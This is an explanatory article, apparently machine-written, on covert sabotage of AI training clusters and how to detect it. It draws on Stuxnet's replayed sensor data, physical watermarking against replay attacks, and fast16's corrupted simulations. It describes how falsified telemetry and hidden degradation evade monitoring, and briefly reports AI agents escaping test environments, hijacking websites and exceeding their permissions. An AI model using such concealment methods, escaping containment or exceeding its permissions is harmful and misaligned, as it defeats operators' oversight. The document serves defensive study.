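# Covert sabotage of AI training infrastructure and how it could be detected

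## How a training cluster is controlled and how its hardware wears out

Covert sabotage of AI training infrastructure is deliberate damage or degradation of the hardware and plant used to train AI systems, disguised as accident, wear or poor engineering. The target may be a processor, the server around it, the network between servers, or the pumps and power supplies that keep the building running. Rivals have a motive to attack large training clusters because they are expensive, hard to replace and fixed in place. These clusters also break down constantly in normal use, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. Detecting it first requires knowing how a healthy cluster runs, who can change its settings, and what its ordinary failures look like.

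### Thousands of machines in step

A training cluster consists of servers that each hold several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from a Korean company that makes cluster-management software, describes a cluster of 63 servers with eight GPUs each, 504 in all, which is small by current standards. The Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, according to an estimate given in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026).

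Whatever the size, training proceeds in steps. In each step every GPU works through its own share of the data or the model and computes corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients. The GPUs then exchange their results, and none of them starts the next step until the exchange is complete. To a first approximation:

step time = time of the slowest machine + time for the exchange

This formula depends on the slowest server, not the average one. If one server in a thousand takes 5% longer to finish its share of the work, the other 999 wait for it, and the whole job runs nearly 5% slower. In some models, servers have to wait for each other more than once a step. A mixture-of-experts model routes each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks spread over different GPUs. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system the team built at Amazon, reports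 that each mixture-of-experts layer has two synchronisation points. A model with 32 such layers therefore has 64 points in a single pass where a slow server can delay its group.

Liu and colleagues also describe a fault that slows training without setting off a hardware alarm. When a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication software sends that GPU's traffic through a neighbour's adapter. The job keeps running, but each step takes 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, which adds about two days to a two-month run. Even though this was an ordinary fault, someone had to go looking for it. Cluster-wide averages are little help to a defender here, because a single bad server hardly changes them but can still slow down all the others.

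### Four layers of control

A control signal is a command or setting that tells equipment how to run, such as a clock limit or a pump speed. Telemetry is the data equipment reports about itself, such as temperature, power and error counts. In a training cluster, both pass through four layers, each usually run by different people. Who can change what varies between operators, who seldom publish their permissions, so the arrangement described below is common but not universal.

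The top layer consists of the training code and the job scheduler, which assigns servers to jobs. Cluster administrators set the scheduler's policies and can withdraw a server from use. Researchers can change the code and configuration of their own jobs. This layer reports step time, throughput, the training loss (the error that training is supposed to reduce) and a history of restarts and withdrawn servers. Step time is probably the most useful single measurement, since it measures what the owner is paying for, but not everyone records it. Lablup's cluster had no throughput measurement for individual steps, and its operators identified slow servers only after noticing that some sessions ran slower than others. Configuration alone can do as much harm as a broken part. Liu and colleagues found that poor settings for the servers' ordinary processors (CPUs) reduced training speed by up to 15%,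 while the GPUs and their reported utilisation stayed the same, so a dashboard of GPU utilisation would not have shown the problem.

The next layer down is the GPU's firmware, low-level software that continually adjusts the chip's voltage and clock frequency to keep it within power and temperature limits. The manufacturer writes the firmware, and server administrators can usually change the limits within a range the manufacturer allows. A customer who rents a virtual machine generally cannot, though one who rents the entire physical server often can. The GPU reports its temperature, power draw, clock frequency and memory errors, and its driver adds numbered fault codes, which were the main way Lablup's operators detected failures. The driver produces no code for a degraded link between the GPU and its server, does not cover network cards or optical cables, and may not produce a code for a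 GPU that merely runs slow.

Slowness at this layer has many possible causes, and a blocked heat sink, a failing power unit and a limit that somebody lowered on purpose could all show up in the same few readings. When a GPU gets too hot, its firmware lowers the clock to protect it. Liu and colleagues recorded a fall from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz, more than a quarter, as the temperature rose from 50 to 77 °C. They also saw servers that did noticeably less useful arithmetic although their utilisation and clock frequency looked normal. The problem was visible only in their power draw, which was 10 to 15% below the cluster average.

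GPU telemetry reaches the operator through software on the server, so whoever controls the server may be able to falsify it. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which intruders mining cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs falsified the utilisation, temperature and power figures. In principle, operators can detect this with an independent measurement, meaning one whose sensor and data path do not pass through the controller being checked. A meter on the rack's power feed would work, because unauthorised computation still draws electricity whatever the server reports.

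The third layer is the management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that monitors and controls the server. It works even when the server's main processor is off. The operator's hardware staff, and sometimes a vendor's support engineers, can use it to switch a server on or off, control its fans and update firmware. It reports board temperatures, fan speeds and supply voltages, and provides a log of hardware events. In Lablup's cluster, management traffic has its own physical network, separate from the computation and storage networks.

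The management controller has its own sensors and its own connection, so it can serve as a check on what the GPU driver reports. It would also give an intruder a lot of power. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* carries CNN's account of a demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium. With certain protections switched off, Eclypsium's researchers used access to a management controller or to a data processing unit (a chip that helps run the data centre) to change a model's parameters in memory, which changed its answers. Two outside experts found the work credible. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that it had identified nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack. The demonstration wore out no hardware, but it is relevant here because anyone who uses the management controller as an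 independent check has to be able to verify the controller too.

The cooling and power plant is at the bottom, and it runs on operational technology (the controllers, sensors and networks that operate physical equipment). Facility engineers set pump speeds, valve positions, coolant temperatures and the behaviour of backup power. Equipment contractors often have maintenance access, and in a leased building the landlord may run the whole plant. The plant's sensors measure flow, pressure, coolant temperature at the inlet and outlet, and the power on each feed. Servers depend on the plant more than they once did. According to Help Net Security, racks of AI accelerators consume between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling.

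A disturbance in one layer tends to surface in another. Reduced coolant flow appears first in the plant's readings, then as hot GPUs with lowered clocks, then as a longer training step. The engineer who sees the longer step often has no access to the pump records, and the facility engineer has no reason to know about the step. Lablup describes a similar but innocent case, in which a storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, not in tests on two to four. The five organisations involved, including the model developer, the GPU maker and the storage supplier, diagnosed it together using a shared monitoring system. Lablup believes no single team could have isolated it. Such a system would also help against sabotage, but it would let more parties learn exactly what the monitoring covers.

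### How hardware ages

Heat ages electronics because many of the processes that degrade a chip, such as the migration of atoms and the slow breakdown of insulating layers, are chemical or physical reactions that speed up with temperature. Engineers describe the effect with the Arrhenius relation:

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

Here $AF$ is the acceleration factor, or how many times faster the part ages at temperature $T_2$ than at $T_1$, with both temperatures in kelvin. $E_a$ is the activation energy, the energy barrier the degrading process has to overcome, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV for silicon parts when they do not know which process dominates.

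A chip that runs at 75 °C instead of 65 °C ages about twice as fast through this process. In kelvin the temperatures are 348.15 and 338.15, and their reciprocals differ by 0.0000849. The ratio $E_a/k$ is 0.7 divided by 8.617 × 10⁻⁵, or about 8,123. The product of these two numbers is 0.69, and the exponential of 0.69 is 1.99. A part that would have lasted ten years therefore lasts about five, provided that this process is what makes it fail.

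The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.3 eV, the same ten-degree rise speeds up ageing by a factor of 1.34, and at 1.0 eV by 2.68. It also depends on exposure, since a chip that spends only a tenth of its hours at the higher temperature ages about 10% faster overall (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.99 = 1.10). An investigator who wants to know whether a batch of GPUs failed too early therefore needs their temperature history over months or years, not just a reading from the day of the failure.

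Temperature cycling does a different kind of damage by fatiguing the solder joints between the chip, its package and the circuit board. These parts expand by different amounts as they warm, so each warming and cooling flexes the joints, which eventually crack. In the usual model, the Coffin–Manson relation, the number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the temperature swing. A GPU that stays steadily hot can therefore have sounder joints than a cooler one whose load keeps starting and stopping.

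Electrical stress damages a chip's internal structure. High current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wiring until a connection thins or breaks, a process called electromigration. The standard formula for electromigration multiplies an Arrhenius term by a power of the current density. Voltage wears down the thin insulation inside transistors. Transistors also switch more slowly as they age, so a chip may no longer finish its calculations reliably at a voltage and clock frequency that were safe when it was new. Meta reports that some devices in its data centres fail computational checks only after months of use, and that such faults depend on voltage, frequency, temperature and age.

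AI training is also unusually hard on a site's power and cooling equipment. All the GPUs in a job start and stop computing together, so the site's power demand can jump within milliseconds. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, which draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are wearing out far sooner than expected. Several of those interviewed described broken cranks on small gas engines, which they attributed to the normal workload. This makes sabotage harder for an investigator to identify, because normal use could also explain early wear at an AI site.

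Many failures fall outside the Arrhenius relation, including solder fatigue from temperature cycling, voltage surges, coolant leaks, manufacturing defects that show up in the first weeks, bits flipped by cosmic rays, and configuration mistakes. Corrosion needs an additional term for humidity. The relation also doesn't describe the drop in clock frequency when a GPU overheats. That slowdown is immediate and ends once the chip cools, but the ageing that built up in the meantime remains.

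### Crashes, slow faults and wrong results

Hardware faults affect a training job in one of three ways. In a crash, a GPU or server stops working, the job halts, and the operators restart it from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, but they know at once that something is wrong and often have an error code to help them find the cause.

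A fail-slow fault leaves a component working but slower than it should be. Amazon's engineers use the term "grey nodes" for the affected servers, which pass the standard health checks but lag under a real workload. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual checks are short and test whether the hardware works, not whether it keeps up its speed for weeks. Slowness alone is weak evidence of bad hardware and even weaker evidence of tampering. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that slow workers reduced the speed of 42.5% of the jobs they studied by at least a tenth. According to Lablup's summary, they traced this mostly to unevenly divided work.

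Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Sometimes it can be noticed indirectly, when a bad calculation yields an invalid number that spreads from GPU to GPU until the cluster halts. Meta describes a worse case, in which a wrong gradient stays within a plausible range. The other GPUs use it as if it were correct, and training appears to progress without the model improving. Meta says the effect takes weeks or months to observe. Restarting from a checkpoint does not help while the faulty device is still in the cluster.

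An accidental defect or a deliberate act can cause any of the three forms of failure, so the form is little evidence of intent. The form mostly determines how long the failure goes unnoticed.

### What counts as covert sabotage, and who could do it

From here on, covert sabotage means deliberate damage or degradation that is meant to look like an accident, wear or poor engineering. It must be both deliberate and disguised, which distinguishes it from several related problems.

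Theft takes something of value, such as computing time or a model's parameters. The cryptocurrency miners falsified telemetry much as a saboteur might, but they had good reason to keep the GPUs working. An openly caused outage is not disguised as wear. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and nobody mistook that damage for wear. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data and leaves the hardware alone. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable, chiefly through poisoned data. The owner may see a similar result, a disappointing model after an expensive run, but the evidence would be in the dataset rather than in equipment records such as pump logs.

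Banerjee and Aarne divide information security into the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they consider availability well looked after because outages cost companies revenue. That argument holds for outages that somebody notices, but it is weaker for a cluster that stays up and delivers a few per cent less than it should. Companies do have a commercial reason to chase such losses, as Amazon's work on Guard shows, but their incentive is to replace the slow server and carry on, because finding out why it was slow takes longer and brings in no revenue.

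Five kinds of actor could plausibly do this.

- **States** have the clearest strategic motive. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which each of two rival nations builds up its own computing power, electricity and water supply and can degrade the other's. Hidden damage also spares a state some of the diplomatic cost of being caught.
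- **Insiders** already hold legitimate access and know where the monitoring is thin. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The allegation concerns spying and not sabotage, and a charge is not a conviction.
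- **Suppliers** build the parts, write the firmware and often keep maintenance access after delivery. An intruder who compromises a supplier inherits that position.
- **Tenants** who rent computing time normally control only their own workloads. Those workloads still heat shared equipment and draw on a shared power supply.
- **AI agents** that run jobs or administer servers have whatever permissions their operators grant them, and sometimes exceed them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes agents escaping test environments and hijacking websites in 2026, though not damaging hardware.

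These categories overlap, since a state can recruit an insider or work through a supplier. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist organisations, but a group that wants publicity gains little from damage that looks like ordinary wear.

### The public record

Two news searches on 4 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of slow hardware sabotage against an AI training cluster, but these searches were not exhaustive. The closest public cases are Stuxnet, which slowly damaged physical equipment unrelated to AI, and the alleged interference by a ByteDance insider, which involved training jobs rather than hardware wear.

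Banerjee and Aarne treat attacks that slow AI development through bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure as out of scope, but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. They also think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI at its current level of capability. Both are judgements about motive, and neither is based on a known incident.

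The lack of recorded sabotage is roughly what one would expect whether nobody has tried it or somebody has succeeded, because successful sabotage would appear in the maintenance logs as a run of bad parts. Lablup's operators had to notice by eye that some sessions ran slower than others. With monitoring like that, operators probably could not tell sabotage from ordinary hardware failure.

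## Stuxnet: slow damage hidden behind false readings

Stuxnet is malicious software that infected industrial controllers to make the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, break early. It was discovered in 2010 and is probably the best-documented case of covert sabotage. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the fullest technical account. Langner, a control-system security specialist, combined an analysis of the code with Iranian television footage of the plant's screens and piping. His evidence is strong on what the code would do but much weaker on how much damage it did.

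### A plant with constant breakages

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall rotor. Iran's Natanz plant used the IR-1, an obsolete European design that reached Iran through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Iran never got it to run reliably, but could build centrifuges faster than they broke. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, said up to 10% of the centrifuges normally failed each year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010).

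Iran built an unusual protection system so that it could keep enriching uranium while centrifuges failed. The centrifuges work in groups of 164, called cascades. Each centrifuge has a vibration sensor and three shut-off valves, which isolate it from the shared pipes if it starts to vibrate. Engineers can then replace it while the others keep running. If several centrifuges close together are isolated, the gas pressure in their neighbours rises, so each section of a cascade also has an exhaust valve to release the excess. Isolated centrifuges appear as grey dots on the control-room screens. Apparently nobody saw a need to hide them, because two grey dots are visible in an official press photograph from a presidential visit in 2008.

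Rotor failure at Natanz was therefore routine, so an engineer who found another broken rotor already had an explanation. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to, because Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

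### Three layers and two attack routines

Langner divides an attack of this kind into three layers. The software spreads towards the plant through the IT layer, which consists of ordinary computers and networks. On the control-system layer, it changes what the industrial controllers do without making them crash. The damage happens on the physical layer, where a pressure or a speed exceeds what some part can stand. At Natanz that part was the rotor. The attack leaves a different trace on each layer: suspicious files on a computer, an altered program on a controller, and a broken rotor. The people who find the broken rotor are usually not the people who could find the files, and a broken rotor by itself looks like the result of wear.

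The older of Stuxnet's two routines attacked the protection system. It infected controllers that each handled up to six cascades, and placed malicious code between each controller's legitimate program and its electrical inputs and outputs. The code usually passed signals through unchanged. During an attack, it trapped gas inside the cascade and kept the exhaust valves shut, and the rising pressure put more mechanical load on the rotors. The code also monitored the centrifuges closely, which suggests to Langner that it was meant to avoid a catastrophe. He concludes that the attackers wanted rotors to break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

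In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler routine that changed the rotors' speed through different controllers, the ones that set the motors' speed. It ran about once a month. One run drove the rotors well above their normal speed. The next slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, taking them through critical speeds at which a rotor vibrates and can break.

### What the operators saw

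Before the pressure attack, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the legitimate program in place of current data. The control-room screens and software alarms took their data from the controller running that program, so they also showed operators a normal plant. The legitimate program kept issuing commands in response to the recording, but they no longer reached the valves.

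The attackers still had to get around the small, separate pressure controllers that would have opened the exhaust valves as the pressure rose. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

The speed attack suspended the legitimate program and used no recording. The program stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right. Many accounts confuse the two routines. Even *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Satchidanandan and Kumar's paper on detecting this sort of attack, attributes the 21-second recording to the speed attack. The distinction matters to a defender because different checks detect a recording and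 a frozen value. A noisy pressure reading that repeats exactly every 21 seconds is suspicious in itself, but a constant speed reading becomes suspicious only when someone changes the speed and the number stays the same.

Natanz had plenty of sensors. Langner compares the cascade hall to an intensive care unit, and notes that the European company Urenco ran basically the same design with little instrumentation. But the readings passed through controllers that Stuxnet had taken over, so more sensors on the same path would only have produced more false readings. A pressure gauge wired to a separate recorder would have given an independent measurement. Staff could also have heard the problem, because, as Langner points out, at least 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up together would have been audible to anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection. He also thinks experienced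 engineers would sooner or later have noticed from the controller's diagnostics that its program kept stopping for long stretches, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the rotor speed.

### How much damage it did

In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They based the estimate on the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports, which list how many cascades were running in each part of the plant. Most of the trouble was in one module, A26, where 12 of the 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, and those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges in total. The reports don't count broken rotors, so the breakage is inferred from the removals.

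Natanz had at most 8,692 centrifuges installed at the time. At a normal failure rate of 10% a year, about 220 would fail in three months, so losing 1,000 in that time would be more than four times the expected number. The true excess was probably larger, since 10% was the top of the officials' range and many of the installed centrifuges were not running.

Albright and colleagues consider whether a bad production batch, rather than Stuxnet, caused the excess failures. They think it would be unusual for Iran to have built its second module, A26, worse than its first, A24, which ran relatively well. A manufacturing fault would also not explain why the A26 centrifuges took so long to fail. The normal motor frequency written into Stuxnet matches the IR-1's almost exactly, which links the code to this type of centrifuge. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor power supply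 that the code checks for, and they call Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation.

The plant's production of enriched uranium, however, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, although it stayed far below what the design should achieve. An operator who watched only the output would have concluded that operations were improving.

Langner is more cautious, calling the outcome unclear because no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and because the problems described in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause. In the same analysis he estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but that figure seems to need the same caution. He adds that Iran's engineers, who faced unexplained failures while trying to run a stolen design from the 1970s, may have come to doubt that they could make it work, an effect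 that no inspection report would record.

### How Stuxnet came to light

A little-known Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found Stuxnet in 2010; in Langner's words it "practically stumbled over the malware". The newer version was detectable by its behaviour on the IT layer. It copied itself from computer to computer and exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which any antivirus researcher would want to look at. The older version looked much like a legitimate project file for Siemens controllers. Somebody submitted a sample to a shared malware-scanning service in 2007, but the antivirus industry recognised it only six years later, using what it had learned from the later versions. Langner doubts that anyone would have found the older attack without the newer one.

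Iranian officials gave a different account. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iranian vigilance had caught the virus and prevented any harm. President Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Neither statement included evidence that a reading at the plant had alerted staff. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010 and was following his group's published findings. The public record therefore does not show that plant monitoring played any part in the discovery.

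Attribution came separately, from high-ranking officials. According to Langner, the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger found perhaps five to ten who were eager to boast about the operation.

### Physical watermarking: a test that a recording fails

Industrial plants obey physical laws, so a defender can check sensor readings against those laws. In an example from a paper published by NIST, the US standards agency, the water level in a tank should rise when an operator opens the intake valve, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the control, the valve or the sensor. But a plant in steady operation gets nearly the same commands all day, so yesterday's readings also fit today's commands. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) points out that an attacker who replays old readings needs no model of the plant.

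Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed an answer in 2009, a year before Stuxnet came to light. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal to its commands and checks that the sensors respond to it. This signal is called a physical watermark. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, gives a compact model of why it works, which needs only one variable here:

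$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b(\bar{u}_t + e_t) + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state of the plant at time $t$, such as the amount by which a coolant is warmer than its target. The controller's ordinary command is $\bar{u}_t$, the watermark is $e_t$, and $w_t$ is random disturbance. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how strongly the next state depends on the present one and on the command. The detector takes the reported reading, $z_t$, and computes a residual, the difference between the reported value and the value the model predicts:

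$$r_{t+1} = z_{t+1} - a z_t - b(\bar{u}_t + e_t)$$

When the readings are genuine, everything cancels except the disturbance $w_t$, which has nothing to do with the watermark. Now suppose the readings are a recording from $\tau$ steps ago. A controller that sets its command from the latest reading will see the old reading and repeat the old command, so the ordinary commands cancel as well. What remains is

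$$r_{t+1} = w_{t-\tau} + b(e_{t-\tau} - e_t)$$

Without a watermark, a replay leaves only old noise in the residual, and old noise has the same statistics as new noise. *DynaMark* (2025), which develops watermarking for industrial machine tools, also concludes that without the added signal, the detector's test cannot tell a replay from normal operation. With a watermark, the residual during a replay contains the current random signal with its sign reversed, because the model's prediction includes the plant's response to that signal and the recording does not. The covariance between the residual and the watermark is zero for genuine readings and $-b\sigma_e^2$ for replayed ones, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the watermark.

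Suppose one extra percentage point of pump speed cools the next temperature reading by 0.1 °C, random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the watermark varies the pump speed with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between residual and watermark is then zero for genuine readings and about 0.41 for a replay. After 100 readings, chance produces correlations of around 0.1, so the replay is easy to detect. If the watermark is half as strong, the correlation under replay falls to 0.24, and the detector needs about 300 readings for the same confidence.

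*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses two tests on the same one-variable model. The first subtracts the watermark's expected effect and checks that only ordinary disturbance remains. The second leaves the effect in and checks that the readings vary by the larger amount expected with the watermark present. A recording made while the watermark was running fails the first test but passes the second, because it contains an old watermark of the same strength.

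The watermark disturbs the plant it protects. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) treats detection as a trade-off against control performance. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), a combined penalty for missing the target and for the effort of correcting it rises in proportion to the watermark's variance. The paper's simulation uses a watermark strong enough to raise that penalty by 40%. The researchers chose that strength for a demonstration, and an operator willing to wait longer to detect an attack could use a weaker watermark. At Natanz even a weak one might have been unwelcome, since slight pressure changes already upset the enrichment and every change of speed was a risk to the rotors.

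The method can fail in several ways:

- The attacker learns the signal. Jang's model assumes that it stays hidden. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, take up the case of an attacker with real-time access to some of the control channels, which earlier designs had left out. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, also found limitations in Mo and Sinopoli's detector when they assumed a different kind of attacker.
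- The model of the plant is poor. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) notes that existing methods generally depend on an explicit model and a small number of measurements. A model that has drifted from the real plant will produce false alarms or miss a replay.
- The readings are genuine and the setting is harmful. If somebody raises a coolant temperature through the normal controls, the sensors report it correctly and respond to the watermark as they should.
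- The fault is innocent. A stuck valve or dead sensor also fails to respond, so a failed test proves neither tampering nor intent.

The first condition would have been hard to meet against Stuxnet, because its code ran inside the controller, where it could have read any watermark that the legitimate program generated. Stuxnet as written ignored the program's commands and replayed its recording, so a watermark would probably have exposed it, but only if a separate machine had checked for the watermark using an uncorrupted record of it. A more careful version of Stuxnet might have passed that check.

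Another defence is to change the plant's behaviour from time to time, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call this a moving target approach and discuss it alongside watermarking. Iran did something similar by accident when it changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over the years. Langner says these changes would have made the pressure attack useless.

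*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports practical tests of watermarking on the systems that balance generation across a power grid and on the electronics that connect small generators to it. The method should also work on a data centre's pumps and power supplies, which are similar enough, though each site would need its own model and would have to decide how much disturbance to accept.

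### From centrifuges to GPUs

A training cluster could suffer the same kind of sabotage as Natanz, even though GPUs are replaceable and heavily instrumented. Iran also had plenty of replacements, with about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and only 4,000 or so running. Spares limit the harm from each failure, but they also make it easy to swap a part without asking why it broke. A more important difference is that Iran built its own centrifuges, while most AI companies have to buy their GPUs and can't make up for losses by producing more. Unlike Natanz, which had no other operator to compare itself with, these companies may get help from their supplier, because a manufacturer that takes back failed GPUs can compare failure rates across customers.

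More instruments help only if their data travel by different routes. A well-run cluster could collect data separately from the GPU's driver, the management controller, a power meter on the rack, the coolant sensors in the plant, and the step time of the training job. A single falsified source would then disagree with the others. Step time would reveal a GPU that somebody has deliberately slowed, but not one that is ageing prematurely. A GPU that runs ten degrees too hot may keep its full speed until it fails, much as enrichment output at Natanz rose while the centrifuges were breaking.

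Comparing neighbouring machines has a similar weakness. An attack through a shared controller affects all the machines it controls, so they look alike. At Natanz the contrast was between modules A26 and A24. In a data centre the useful comparison would be between halls with separate cooling and controllers.

Watermarking transfers best to the cooling plant, where an operator could vary a pump's speed slightly and look for the response in a temperature sensor that the pump's controller can't alter, in addition to ordinary heat-balance checks. Varying the GPUs' clock limits during training would slow the whole job, so that test is better run on idle servers. The training job also provides a weaker signal without any deliberate variation, because genuine power readings should rise and fall with the activity in the job's log, while a replayed earlier recording would not match it. But anyone who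 can see the job's timing can predict this pattern. Physical response tests also don't help against malware that, like fast16, corrupts calculations without interfering with the machinery.

An attack on a cluster would also be easier to rehearse than Stuxnet was. Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers must have had a working replica of a cascade, running on real uranium hexafluoride, which would require a state's resources. He expects later attackers to prefer standardised equipment, because what they learn at one site applies at the next. Many GPU servers and cooling controllers are commercial products, so anyone with enough money can buy or rent the same models and study how they fail. Defenders can do this too, and because they have operating records, they should know better than an outsider what normal failure looks like.

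## fast16: malware that corrupted calculations

fast16 is malicious software from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations on Windows computers. Unlike Stuxnet, it damaged no machinery and falsified only the calculation. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so engineers who repeated a simulation on a second machine would probably have got the same wrong answer. AI training has a similar weakness, because a training run is a long calculation whose correct result nobody knows in advance.

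The security firm SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16 in April 2026, about twenty years after the software was built. Neither that analysis nor later ones include a victim's account. The evidence consists of the code, one leaked document and the history of the period.

### What the code shows

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that the two main files carry dates from July and August 2005. Developers can forge such dates, but two other details are consistent with them. The central component does not run on Windows 7 or later. The Hacker News adds that fast16 looks for security products from Sygate, which Symantec bought in August 2005, discontinuing its products by that November.

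One part of fast16 spread it through the network. The other part was a driver, low-level software that loads with the operating system. Whenever the computer read certain programs from disk, the driver changed selected instructions as they loaded into memory. The program files on disk apparently stayed intact, so comparing them with the vendors' originals would not have revealed the change. A list of the machine's drivers would have included fast16's, and Symantec now recommends checking for drivers that don't belong.

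fast16 normally refused to install itself where it found any of 18 security products. This left defenders a possible check by accident, since a protected machine on the same network would have stayed clean and given different answers.

Identifying the programs that fast16 altered took longer. SentinelOne searched software of the period for the instruction patterns that fast16 looks for and found three candidates. Days later, Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), reconstructed how the inserted code changed a result. Reversemode had no solid evidence about the target and guessed that it was the simulated strength of materials. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial packages that simulate crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. SentinelOne's candidates had included LS-DYNA but not AUTODYN.

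Symantec also found that the tampering begins only during a full-scale simulation of an explosive detonation that meets several further conditions, which together point to nuclear weapons research. A car-crash simulation on the same infected computer produces correct results. An engineer who suspected the software and ran a standard test case with a known answer would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

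The code covers up to ten builds of the two programs, with separate rules for each. Symantec concludes that the operation lasted for years and followed the target's software updates.

### Target, author and effect

The code contains no name or address that identifies a victim. The case that Iran was the target rests on the type of simulation, the date, and publications showing that Iranian researchers used both programs. The Institute for Science and International Security calls Iran "a credible target" in an analysis that appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter reports that nuclear experts are certain that Iran was the target, but David Albright, the institute's president, says in the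 same article that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

There is less evidence about who wrote fast16. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leak included a list of driver names, with instructions for NSA operators who found one on a computer. The instruction for fast16 was to carry on. This suggests the NSA knew of fast16 and considered it friendly, which is consistent with an American, Israeli or other allied author but doesn't prove there was one.

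SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is doubtful. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a reply from the Chinese security firm Antiy, points out that preparations for Stuxnet had begun by 2005. Antiy is a partisan source and treats SentinelOne's publication as an American influence operation. But Zetter Zero Day agrees with Antiy on the dates and describes the two programs as contemporaries.

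Symantec says the users' reaction to the false results "remains unclear". Its researchers think the results would have looked reasonable to a layman, but that an expert might have noticed they were inconsistent. fast16 changed only some of the output values, so the changed values no longer agreed with quantities that depended on them.

The order of the rules may be a sign that users noticed something wrong. The rules for one older version of the software appear after those for a newer one. If the malware's developers added rules as they needed them, users may have blamed the newer version for their odd results and gone back to the older one, leading the developers to add rules for it too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

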